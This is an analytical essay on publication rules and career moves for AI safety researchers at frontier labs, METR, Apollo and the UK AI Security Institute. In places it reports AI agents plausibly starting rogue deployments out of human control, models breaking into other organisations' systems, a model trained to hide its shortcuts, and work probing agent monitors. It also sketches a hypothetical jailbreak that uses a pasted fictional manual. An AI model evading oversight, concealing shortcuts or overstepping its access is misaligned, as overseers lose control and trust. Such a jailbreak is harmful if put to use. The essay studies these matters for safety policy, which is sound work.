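The comparison also starts and ends in unusual quarters. Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind in the second quarter of 2023. If Zeki counted Brain researchers as arrivals when they changed their online profiles, the starting ratio is too high. Zeki compiled the data in August 2026, about halfway through the final quarter, so the final ratio covers only a few weeks.

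According to Zeki, DeepMind made 49% of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer hires. If total hires in the region had tripled from 1,000 to 3,000, DeepMind's own would have risen from 490 to 558. Zeki says Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI gained the most from DeepMind's lost share, and a lab can lose share to new employers without becoming less attractive.

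Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had since left. That is equivalent to losing about 11% of the group a year, only slightly above the 9% for engineers at large technology companies. DeepMind had also reassigned most of the authors to other projects during the year before July 2026, which would give them a reason to leave regardless of the publication rules.

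Zeki Data (2025) calls its data the most accurate of their kind, but the dataset is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it classifies people or dates their moves.

### Whether the publication rules caused the decline

The timing fits Zeki's suggestion only loosely. The Financial Times reported the embargo in April 2025, two years after Zeki's starting point, but Carlini's account and DeepMind's explanation suggest that the rules had been tightening since about the time of the 2023 merger. If the rules mattered a great deal, the ratio should have fallen faster after each tightening. Two figures more than three years apart can't show whether it did, and anything else that changed at DeepMind in between could explain them equally well.

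Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers from rivals, frustration at DeepMind's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. The publication explanation came from Zeki, not from these employees. In Nolan's earlier article, employees also described frustration with the lab's leaders and burnout, with one engineer working 60-hour weeks. Google had missed several release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, and hundreds of staff had protested against its military work.

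The financial reason could easily outweigh publishing. An Anthropic employee who received $100,000 of shares in 2023 held about $23 million on paper by August 2026, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026). The holding of someone who joined in late 2025 had grown fivefold. A researcher joining in August 2026 had missed those gains but could hope for more. For example, a researcher who received $1 million of shares and expected them to rise by 20% in a year would expect to gain $200,000. By comparison, the biologists in Stern's survey valued an open job at about $30,000 a year in 2026 prices.

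DeepMind's move towards products is harder to separate from its publication rules. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were suddenly asked to build products for Google. A researcher who had to give up open-ended work for Gemini might blame either change for their resignation, and ending the embargo would not restore the open-ended work.

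Figures from other labs partly support the idea that publication limits drive researchers away. In 2025 Meta hired 3 people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22. DeepMind and Meta have the lowest ratios, and they are also the two labs where staff complained of new review requirements in 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic also limit publication, and both have much higher ratios than DeepMind. OpenAI's limits contributed to the departures of Brundage and Cunningham, and Anthropic withholds its research on training models.

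Growth accounts for part of this difference. Anthropic's technical staff grew by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. At those rates, the formula gives annual staff losses of about 7% for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI. These estimates are rough because they combine average growth since 2022 with ratios for 2025 alone. They still suggest that people leave OpenAI at a fairly high rate, despite its ratio of 5.7.

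Strict publication rules may also drive away fewer researchers than rules that tighten after they join. Most of Anthropic's staff joined recently and could have known beforehand that the company would not publish how it trains its models. DeepMind recruited many of its researchers when it was more open, then tightened its rules. High ratios at other secretive labs therefore don't rule out an effect at DeepMind.

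The destinations of people who left DeepMind suggest that publishing was not the main concern for most of them. At least 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which all restrict publication. The rest, at most 40%, includes everyone who went to a university or nonprofit, founded a start-up or joined another company. Carlini is an exception, since he chose Anthropic expecting to publish his security work there. Google is also the largest source of recruits for both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry, so both would probably hire many people from DeepMind whatever its rules were.

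DeepMind's embargo applied to papers on generative AI, so it should have most affected people who work on language models. Zeki's data show a slight sign of this. Specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of the people who left in the last year, but only 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan describes this as a net loss. But if DeepMind was hiring two people for each one who left, 100 departures would include about 19 of these specialists and 200 arrivals would include about 31, a net gain of about 12. Rivals also compete hardest for people with these skills, which could produce the same pattern without an embargo.

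Zeki's records could support a better test, a difference-in-differences comparison of language-model researchers at DeepMind with similar researchers at a lab whose rules stayed the same. Until someone runs that test, Zeki's suggestion is a reasonable guess about some of the people who left.

### Independent retention figures

SignalFire (2025) used public LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. The table compares its results with Zeki's.

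| Company | Still employed after two years (SignalFire) | People hired for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

DeepMind nearly matches Anthropic on SignalFire's measure but is far behind it on Zeki's, partly because the figures cover different years. SignalFire's figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the last of them reached the two-year mark in early 2025.

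By Carlini's account, DeepMind was already making papers harder to publish during those years. It still kept 78% of its new employees for two years, equivalent to losing about 12% a year. This suggests that the early tightening did not cause a rush to leave, although long non-competes may have kept some British staff from leaving. SignalFire's figures are too early to show the effect of the embargo that the Financial Times reported. They also include employees who never write papers, and LinkedIn profiles seldom show whether someone resigned or lost their job.

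SignalFire also found that engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way, and 8 times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. Differences in size probably explain some of this. If a lab with 3,000 engineers and a lab with 500 each lose 2% of their engineers to the other, 60 people will move one way and 10 the other, a ratio of 6 to 1 even if the two labs are equally attractive employers. SignalFire says some of the imbalance was to be expected because DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team.

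SignalFire credits Anthropic's retention partly to the autonomy it gives researchers, but this explanation rests on what employees say, and SignalFire's report doesn't measure autonomy at any lab. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that he would not match Meta's enormous offers and that employees were staying anyway. They may have stayed for the mission or the research, or because they owned shares that were rising quickly in value.

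Measurements of the same company can differ considerably. SignalFire counted two engineers joining Meta for each one who left over the year to August 2025, while Zeki, which looked at research and advanced engineering staff, found a ratio of 3 to 1 for 2025. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), which reports SignalFire's ratio, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI are too small and too young for anyone to judge their retention well. SignalFire's 2026 report has no retention figures for individual labs, so it can't show whether DeepMind kept fewer people after the embargo.

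### Safety staff

Neither Zeki nor SignalFire gives separate figures for people who work on safety. Zeki also leaves out managers and non-technical staff, so it would probably not have counted Brundage. Safety teams are so small that a large change in their departures could go unnoticed in the totals. Suppose a lab has 2,000 technical staff, 60 of whom work on safety, and 200 leave in a normal year, including 6 from the safety teams. If a new publication rule doubled safety departures, the total would rise only from 200 to 206.

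In a rare count of safety staff, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and had only about 16 left by August of that year. SignalFire's retention figure for OpenAI means that about 18% of employees leave each year, so a group of 30 would normally lose five or six. The safety staff appear to have left much faster. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, so publication limits may have contributed to some of these departures. His figures are approximate, and he had resigned over safety himself. The 14 who were gone may also have included people who had moved to other teams or been dismissed.

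## Publication terms at nonprofit and government employers

Like Tom Cunningham, safety researchers Joe Benton and Josh Engels left frontier labs for METR. Both moved in late August 2026, Benton from Anthropic and Engels from Google DeepMind. METR publishes much of its work, but its staff must also keep the secrets of the companies whose models they test.

### Why Benton and Engels moved

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that AI companies are on track to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society, and that competition pushes all of them to underinvest in safety. He thinks holding AI progress to its present pace could be a win, but he doubts there will be political will for this while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building. At METR, he wants to show that independent checks are possible.

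Engels enjoyed his work at DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He wrote that there was a "terrifying chance" of AI causing immense harm within five years. He plans to study how training produces misalignment (behaviour that a model's developers did not intend) and whether current remedies are good enough.

Neither man gave publication limits as a reason. In the stay-or-leave model, both seem to have moved for the chance to affect AI safety (m) rather than the share of their work they could publish (p). Brundage left OpenAI partly because he wanted to be less biased, and that reason is closer to theirs than his complaint about publication review.

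Benton's plan still depends on being able to report findings publicly, because an independent check does little for the public if its results stay private. He may care less about conference papers than about what METR's agreements with companies allow it to reveal.

### What METR and Apollo let their staff publish

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only a few people inside METR may see. Facts about unreleased models are among the most restricted. Only the researchers testing a model may read its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. More staff can see METR's own methods, test tasks and software, and METR eventually publishes much of this work.

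The rules also cover what METR staff say about AI companies. Staff may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that one model did better than another in METR's tests. Except in official communications, METR asks staff not to say that no lab has anything close to a certain ability, because listeners could take the remark as inside knowledge. METR also warns staff that betting on public prediction markets, or confirming that METR does not have access to a model, could reveal a secret.

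A researcher who leaves a lab to speak freely about how capable its models are could find working at METR frustrating. Besides the former employer's secrets, the researcher would have to keep those of every company that gives METR access.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, restricts its work more by default. Its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), puts every new project at the highest level of privacy, and anyone who wants to lower the level has to justify it. Under an earlier version, Apollo's director normally set the level after consulting whoever had proposed the project. Apollo also promised to actively try to publish everything it considered safe.

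Apollo says it withholds some research because the findings could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Such a risk of harm from spreading true information is called an information hazard. For example, a demonstration of how a model hides its intentions might help someone train a model to do so. A researcher who thought a lab was blocking papers for commercial reasons may accept this reason more readily. But a researcher who disagrees with the director about the danger still can't publish the work.

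Ownership matters less at nonprofit and government employers than at a company with patents to license. METR has released Hawk, its system for running very large numbers of tests, as open source (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026). Anyone who helped build Hawk can keep using the released version at their next employer, whoever owns the copyright.

### How access limits what an evaluator can say

Suppose a nonprofit wants to test whether an unreleased model could switch off the software that monitors it. Only the lab has the model, so the nonprofit must ask for access. The lab has good reason to hesitate, because a leak could help its competitors. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

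When a nonprofit wants to test an unreleased model, the lab asks it to sign a confidentiality agreement. Test results are information about the model, so a broadly worded agreement covers the results as well as the lab's secrets. The nonprofit then needs the lab's permission to publish its findings, and the lab can delay its answer or ask for changes. The nonprofit may discover a danger that it can't describe to anyone except the lab. If it refuses to sign, it can test only models that are already public.

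METR's terms have improved. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal and said it did not yet have formal arrangements with guaranteed access. Some later agreements required METR to submit its reports to the company for review and approval.

The best-documented terms come from a METR pilot study in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could reveal. METR then wrote a public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

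METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. The first conclusion was unfavourable to all four companies, and the terms did not prevent METR from publishing it.

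The terms did let a company withdraw from the study for any reason until it approved the release of its information, and METR would not tell the public about the withdrawal. If, in a hypothetical study of ten companies, three had poor monitoring and two of those three withdrew, readers would see one poor result among eight companies (12.5%) instead of three among ten (30%), and could not tell that any companies had withdrawn.

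Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the fact highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR also says that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected both the design of the study and how hard it argued over removals. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

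Some of these limits would be familiar to a researcher who left DeepMind because reviewers there disliked controversial results, but METR controls the final text and can tell readers about the limits. METR stands by its conclusions and calls the pilot an excellent step, but wants clearer standards for what future evaluators may see and disclose. Apollo's more recent agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this by letting Apollo tell readers how removals affect its conclusions.

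These agreements can also leave a company's staff unsure what they may tell an evaluator, which became part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

### Money and conflicts of interest

METR and Apollo disagree about whether an evaluator should take money from the companies it tests. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier labs. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. But it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as for tests.

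Apollo Research generally asks companies to pay a fair market price for its work, as they would pay an accountant. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from companies it tests or expects to test. These rules stop a company from paying for a particular answer, but Apollo still has an interest in being hired again. METR faces much the same pressure, even without being paid.

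Conflict-of-interest policies affect researchers who arrive from a lab with shares in it. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. A former Anthropic employee who kept Anthropic shares could therefore work on OpenAI's models but not on Anthropic's, which they know best. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. Selling shares that are rising as fast as Anthropic's have could cost a researcher far more than the cut in salary.

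Barnes had also signed OpenAI's exit agreement, which banned criticism of the company. She says she had assumed that OpenAI could not really sue her for a true and reasonable statement, and lawyers have since told her that the agreement is probably unenforceable. Such a contract is still awkward for someone whose job is to report on the company, so an evaluator needs to know what its recruits have signed.

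Some critics object to personal ties rather than money. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that METR is not independent because it grew out of a research centre led by a former housemate of Anthropic's chief executive. The article gives no example of METR softening a finding because of this connection. But AI safety is a small field, and as more lab researchers move to METR, more of its staff will assess the work of former colleagues.

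### Official secrecy and civil service rules

Employees of the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, are civil servants. The Civil Service Code forbids them from disclosing official information without authority, even after they leave. They generally need clearance to publish or speak about their official work. They must also be politically impartial, which limits what they can say publicly about government policy, so an official who thinks ministers are too relaxed about AI has to argue this internally or resign.

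The Official Secrets Act 1989 adds criminal penalties of up to two years in prison. For most officials, it covers unauthorised disclosures that damage defence, international relations or the work of the security services, among other interests. Intelligence staff can commit an offence by disclosing security or intelligence information even if the disclosure does no damage. The same rule applies to other people if the government has formally notified them that they are subject to it.

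If an official at the institute found that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, a paper on how to measure such help might pass clearance while the model's answers stayed secret indefinitely. An official who published the answers anyway would risk dismissal and a lawsuit, as a company researcher would, and might also risk prison. British whistleblower law would not help, because it does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime.

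These rules allow plenty of ordinary research. The institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, as open source in 2024. The Crown normally owns the copyright in what civil servants write at work, but an open licence lets anyone, including former staff, use it. The institute also has no product sales that a bad result could hurt, although, like METR, it needs companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

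Leaving a UK government job can take longer than leaving an American lab. Under the government's business appointment rules, a department can make some former officials wait before they start at a company, or forbid them to lobby the government for a time. This raises c, the cost of leaving, much as a non-compete does, though the rules are meant to prevent officials from favouring a future employer.

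### Pay, computing power and job security

Suppose a researcher at a lab earns $300,000 a year and can publish 30% of their work. At a nonprofit, the same researcher would spend 60% of their time on methods, all of which the nonprofit publishes, and 40% on confidential evaluations, half of which it publishes, so they could publish 80% of their work. If publishing everything rather than nothing is worth $100,000 a year to the researcher, the additional 50 percentage points are worth $50,000, and a nonprofit salary of $250,000 would be just as attractive.

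Nonprofits can't match the largest offers. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a nonprofit of its kind, but Meta offered a single researcher three and a half times as much.

Computing power is harder to compare. METR's free access lets it run companies' models on a large scale, but not retrain them or examine their weights. A lab can directly test Engels's question about how training produces misalignment by training a frontier model in two different ways. An outsider has to use smaller open models or persuade a company to share its records. Companies could also end METR's free access, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with them.

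Jobs at a nonprofit depend on continued donations. If METR employed 60 people at an average cost of $400,000 each, including overheads, $71 million would last about three years. Government staff depend on ministers' priorities instead. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute and turned its attention more towards crime and national security. A researcher who had joined to study other risks could have kept the job but lost the chance to study them.

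### Visits and joint appointments

An evaluator can also send staff to work briefly inside a company. The visitors see systems that outsiders can't, but the evaluator still employs and pays them, so their promotions don't depend on the company's approval. METR has published findings from two such visits, and The Blaze reports the initial length of a third, an investigation of four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems.

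| Visitors | Host | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| One METR employee | Anthropic | Three weeks | Weaknesses in agent monitoring and security |
| One METR and one Redwood Research employee | OpenAI | Three weeks | Weaknesses in agent monitoring |
| METR | Anthropic | Eight weeks at first | Four break-ins by Anthropic's models |
| Six Apollo employees | OpenAI | Four months | Examination of OpenAI's models, with two public reports |

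Both three-week visits uncovered new vulnerabilities, so even a short stay can produce results worth publishing. An Anthropic employee proposed the visit there to METR, so such visits depend on the host wanting them. Three weeks is enough time to attack a monitor but probably too short to study how a model changes over months of training.

An academic could do that kind of study by taking a year's leave from a university to work at a lab, then returning to a secure post. Papers written during the visit would normally go through the lab's publication review, and the confidentiality agreement would still apply after the academic returned to campus. The academic might come back with a much better idea of which problems matter but be unable to explain to students how they know. At Anthropic, where employees' first shares vest after six months, a visitor on ordinary terms could also return owning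 shares in a company they intend to study.

A researcher with a joint appointment works for two employers at once. Yann LeCun, for instance, remained a professor at New York University while he was Meta's chief AI scientist.

Joint appointments work best when the two jobs cover different subjects. If a professor studies monitoring at both a lab and a university, the lab can argue that any good idea in the university's papers came from its confidential work. Before starting, the professor needs a written agreement on which projects belong to the university and whether the lab may review papers about them.

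## Arguments for open research and for institutional control

Apollo and METR don't sell AI models, yet they keep some of their findings private. A researcher who objects to a publication rule therefore needs to show more than the employer's commercial motive, because the rule might still protect the public.

Much of the debate still uses distinctions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A lab can decide separately how open to be about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. People who argue for publishing usually have safety findings and warnings in mind, while people who argue for control are usually thinking of code, attack methods and ways to build stronger models, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

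### The case for publishing

Bostrom argues that people can fool themselves about an AI system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get less objective feedback about safety. A team that overrates its model's mathematical ability will find out at the next test, but may not notice for years if it overrates the model's honesty. Outsiders with no stake in the answer can correct that bias, so safety research may gain more from outside scrutiny than other AI research does.

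Publication also lets every developer use a safety method. Suppose five labs each have a 2% chance of a serious accident a year, and one of them finds a way to halve that risk. The expected number of accidents falls from 0.10 to 0.09 a year if that lab keeps the method to itself, and to 0.05 if it publishes the method and the others adopt it.

Openness about risks matters to people who don't read technical papers. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its AI systems without the public knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and to face stricter rules for reporting accidents and near misses. In October 2026, 400 scientists asked for an international body that would keep a registry of serious AI security incidents and eventually make it public, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for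 global AI oversight body*. Yann LeCun did not sign. He attributes the recent incidents to engineering failures rather than to any threat to human existence, but engineers would presumably want a record of those failures too.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, make a related argument for the freedom to talk to outside experts, as distinct from the freedom to publish. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that safety staff see risks before anyone else and need outside experts to work out what to do about them. They call the freedom to have these conversations "an essential safety mechanism". They have a personal stake in this argument, but it would hold even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them.

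Publishing a safety finding doesn't guarantee any of these benefits. Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat an experiment on a frontier model, and a competitor may ignore a safety method that makes its product slower.

If the argument for openness is right about careers, a lab that relaxes its publication rules should keep more of the researchers who care most about publishing. Bostrom expects the desire to show one's skill to be strongest among the most capable young researchers. Wu's finding that papers attract outside offers already counts somewhat against the prediction about retention. That prediction would look wrong if a lab relaxed its rules and its most eager authors then left faster than similar researchers at other labs. The safety part of the argument would fail if outsiders rarely caught mistakes in published safety work, or if rival labs rarely used that work.

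### When a finding helps attackers

The argument about information hazards in AI became public in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews, so it released the model in stages. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced a version of GPT-2 and published it to show that withholding it was pointless.

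*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why the arguments for openness work for ordinary software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

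Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. For both groups, this depends on whether they would get the knowledge even without publication ("counterfactual possession") and on their ability to understand and apply it. For defenders, it also depends on how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

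The attackers who gain most from a paper are skilled enough to use its finding but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing code extends the zone to people who couldn't write their own from a description, and publishing model weights extends it to people who can't afford to train a model.

Researchers often say that a competitor will soon publish the same result, so their own paper makes no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept this excuse, because if everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

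### One flaw in a chatbot

Suppose a safety researcher finds that a chatbot normally refuses to explain how to break into a company's network, but complies if the user first pastes in a long fictional manual written in a certain style. The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to this hypothetical flaw.

| Factor | The chatbot flaw | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' chance of finding it anyway | Fairly high, since it takes patience rather than expertise and attackers share tricks | Publishing |
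| Attackers' ability to use it | Very high, since they only need to copy some text | Secrecy |
| Defenders' chance of finding it anyway | Low, since a model may have thousands of such weaknesses | Publishing |
| People who would work on a fix | Many more if academics and other labs can study the trick | Publishing |
| Existence of a good fix | Doubtful, since a filter may miss a reworded manual | Secrecy |
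| Ease of spreading the fix | Easy if the company runs the model on its own servers, very hard if people have downloaded it | Depends on the model |

The last factor can outweigh all the others, so counting the entries would be a mistake. Suppose 20 groups of attackers would discover the trick by themselves, and 60 would use it if they read about it. If the researcher tells nobody and the developer takes a year to find the flaw, 20 groups can use it for 12 months, or 240 group-months.

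If the researcher publishes immediately and the developer blocks the trick on its own servers a month later, 60 groups can use it for one month each, or 60 group-months in total. The best choice is to warn the developer privately and publish after the fix, which leaves only 20 groups able to use it for a month, or 20 group-months. OpenAI's policy on flaws in other organisations' software follows the same reasoning.

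The answer changes if anyone can download the model, because attackers can keep using the old copy after the developer releases a corrected one. Publication then gives 60 groups a full year, or 720 group-months, which is three times the figure for secrecy. The 720 figure overstates the damage, though, because a skilled group can often retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing requests and doesn't need the trick.

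Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. AI can exploit human habits that nobody can patch. For example, criminals used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop trusting voices they know. But this comparison leaves out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth and better knowledge of what labs are doing, so a paper could do more to help misuse than to prevent it and still be worth publishing.

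Publishing alignment research should often help attackers less, relative to defenders, than publishing research on misuse. For example, Google found that it had accidentally taught a model to hide its shortcuts, a result that was mainly useful to other developers and of little use to attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework can cover unintended harm of this kind if careless users are substituted for attackers. They add that researchers can sometimes delay a paper until they have fixed the technology itself.

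### Races, revenue and personal judgement

The strongest argument for keeping methods secret is that sharing them intensifies competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, Bostrom argues, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the lead. A leader with rivals close behind can't stop to make its system safe without losing its position. In one of his examples, the safety work takes six months after the rest of the system is ready, and a developer that does the work may lose the lead to a less careful one. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

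A larger field also makes it less likely that every developer will pause. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to pause, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten.

This argument looks weaker now than it did in 2017. Frontier labs withhold most of their training methods, yet Benton still describes competition as pushing them all to underinvest in safety. Secrecy helps a leading lab pause only if the lab is comfortably ahead and wants to pause. Staff who move between labs also take much of the knowledge with them. Secrecy has clearly not stopped the race, though the labs might be racing even harder if they published everything.

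Secrecy can also leave a few companies in control of a very powerful technology. In *Clopen AI*, an early response to Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) said many people were right to fear such a concentration of power. Bostrom agrees that openness would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, but he worries more that a world with many independent developers could not coordinate to prevent a disaster.

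Companies also need income to pay for research. Suppose a training method would cost a lab $50 million to develop. It would earn the lab $80 million if competitors couldn't copy it for two years, but only $30 million if they could copy it immediately. The lab would develop the method only if it could keep it secret. Bostrom lists several reasons why companies do open research anyway. Copying an idea takes time, doing research keeps a company's staff skilled enough to use other people's discoveries, and the company may own something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads. He could not say whether a general rule favouring openness would speed up AI research or slow it down.

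Individual researchers may also misjudge what is safe to release. If five people on a team could each publish a dangerous result, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmless, there is a 41% chance that at least one will publish it. Institutional review reduces this risk, but company reviewers can also withhold harmless results by mistake, sometimes for commercial reasons. The need for a second opinion is a good argument for review, but not for letting a company alone decide whether to publish results that could embarrass it.

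If the argument for institutional control is right, strict rules should mostly drive away people who want papers for their own sake. Safety researchers who worry about misuse should stay, especially if reviewers give them honest reasons for refusing publication. Review records could weaken the argument if they showed that a lab blocked harmless but unflattering results as often as dangerous ones. So could evidence that attackers usually had the withheld knowledge already, or that the researchers who resigned over the rules were the ones most worried about misuse.

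### Publishing safety findings and withholding the rest

Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. In the example of the five labs, publishing only safety work would still reduce the expected number of accidents to 0.05 a year without showing anyone how to build a stronger model. It would also suit safety researchers who would rather not help their employer's competitors.

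The proviso is the main difficulty, because many safety methods also improve products, as training with human feedback did. At present, the company decides whether the proviso applies to a paper.

Even defensive research can help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly so that others could learn to detect such articles. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, when the researchers used their detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could have filtered articles the same way.

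A narrower version of the policy avoids some of these problems. A lab could by default publish evidence of a danger, withhold only the details that would help someone cause harm or copy a product, and disclose that it had withheld them, as OpenAI's agreement allows Apollo to do.

Bostrom suggests that a lab could also be selective about when it publishes, sharing its work freely while very powerful AI is far off and stopping when it gets close. However, a lab that can become secretive whenever it likes can't credibly promise to share its work. This is also a problem for job candidates, as DeepMind's researchers learned after joining. If a lab lets a researcher publish 80% of their work today, but there is an even chance that it will soon cut this to 30%, a candidate should expect to publish about 55%.

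A lab with a selective policy should keep its safety researchers but lose some colleagues who work on making models stronger and can't publish. If safety researchers left as fast as those colleagues, and similar labs without the policy showed the same pattern, the policy would not be helping to keep them. The lab might have classified too much of their work as commercial, or they might be leaving over the company's conduct and never have cared much about papers.

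### Bengio's appeal and its critics

Looser publication rules would do little for a researcher who thinks the whole company is dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped create modern AI, addressed such people in an open letter on 8 October 2026. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he describes how he once ignored warnings about his own research because he loved the work and needed to believe it was harmless. He asks lab employees to consider whether they are doing the same.

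Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and says he doesn't want to judge people who stay. As an alternative, he describes LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio is therefore also recruiting for LawZero, but the funding makes his appeal more practical because people who leave a lab need somewhere to continue their research.

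Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the opposite choice a year earlier. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains that he was joining the company to help decide what character and values its Claude models should have. He chose to join even though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and believes that a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, use today's knowledge to build AI far more capable than people.

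Carlsmith joined a frontier AI lab because he thought he could do more good there than elsewhere, though he wasn't sure of it. He thinks society needs both limits on AI development and progress in making AI safe, and that a frontier lab can help with both, for example by sharing convincing evidence of danger. He also wanted to see how a lab works in practice after years of writing about AI from outside one.

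Publication terms were a key concern for him, and like Carlini, he was well known enough to negotiate them before he started. He needs Anthropic's approval only for public writing that is specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the company informally updated about his plans. If he finds he can't do the public writing he wants, he will treat that as "a strong reason to leave". He also plans to arrange his finances so that he can leave easily, which keeps c low in the stay-or-leave model.

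Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that if a worried researcher turns down an alignment job at a frontier lab, an equally able person who doesn't care about the risk will take it. That person will concentrate on releasing the current model instead of on methods that might work for much stronger ones. Halberstadt adds that resigning influences the employer and the public more than refusing to apply does, and recommends that people announce before they join what would make them quit.

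A commenter on the post drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if someone just as good would do the job, the worried researcher can safely do something else, and that organisations such as METR need people who care about the risk. The commenter also doubted that someone just as good would take the job, because some alignment jobs apparently stay empty or go to much weaker candidates.

Suppose a researcher's contribution to safety would score 10 inside the lab and 6 in an outside job that nobody else would fill.

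| If the researcher leaves the lab | Replacement's score | What staying adds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally worried but slightly weaker researcher takes over | 8 | 2 | Leave |
| Someone interested only in shipping takes over | 3 | 7 | Stay |
| The post stays empty | 0 | 10 | Stay |

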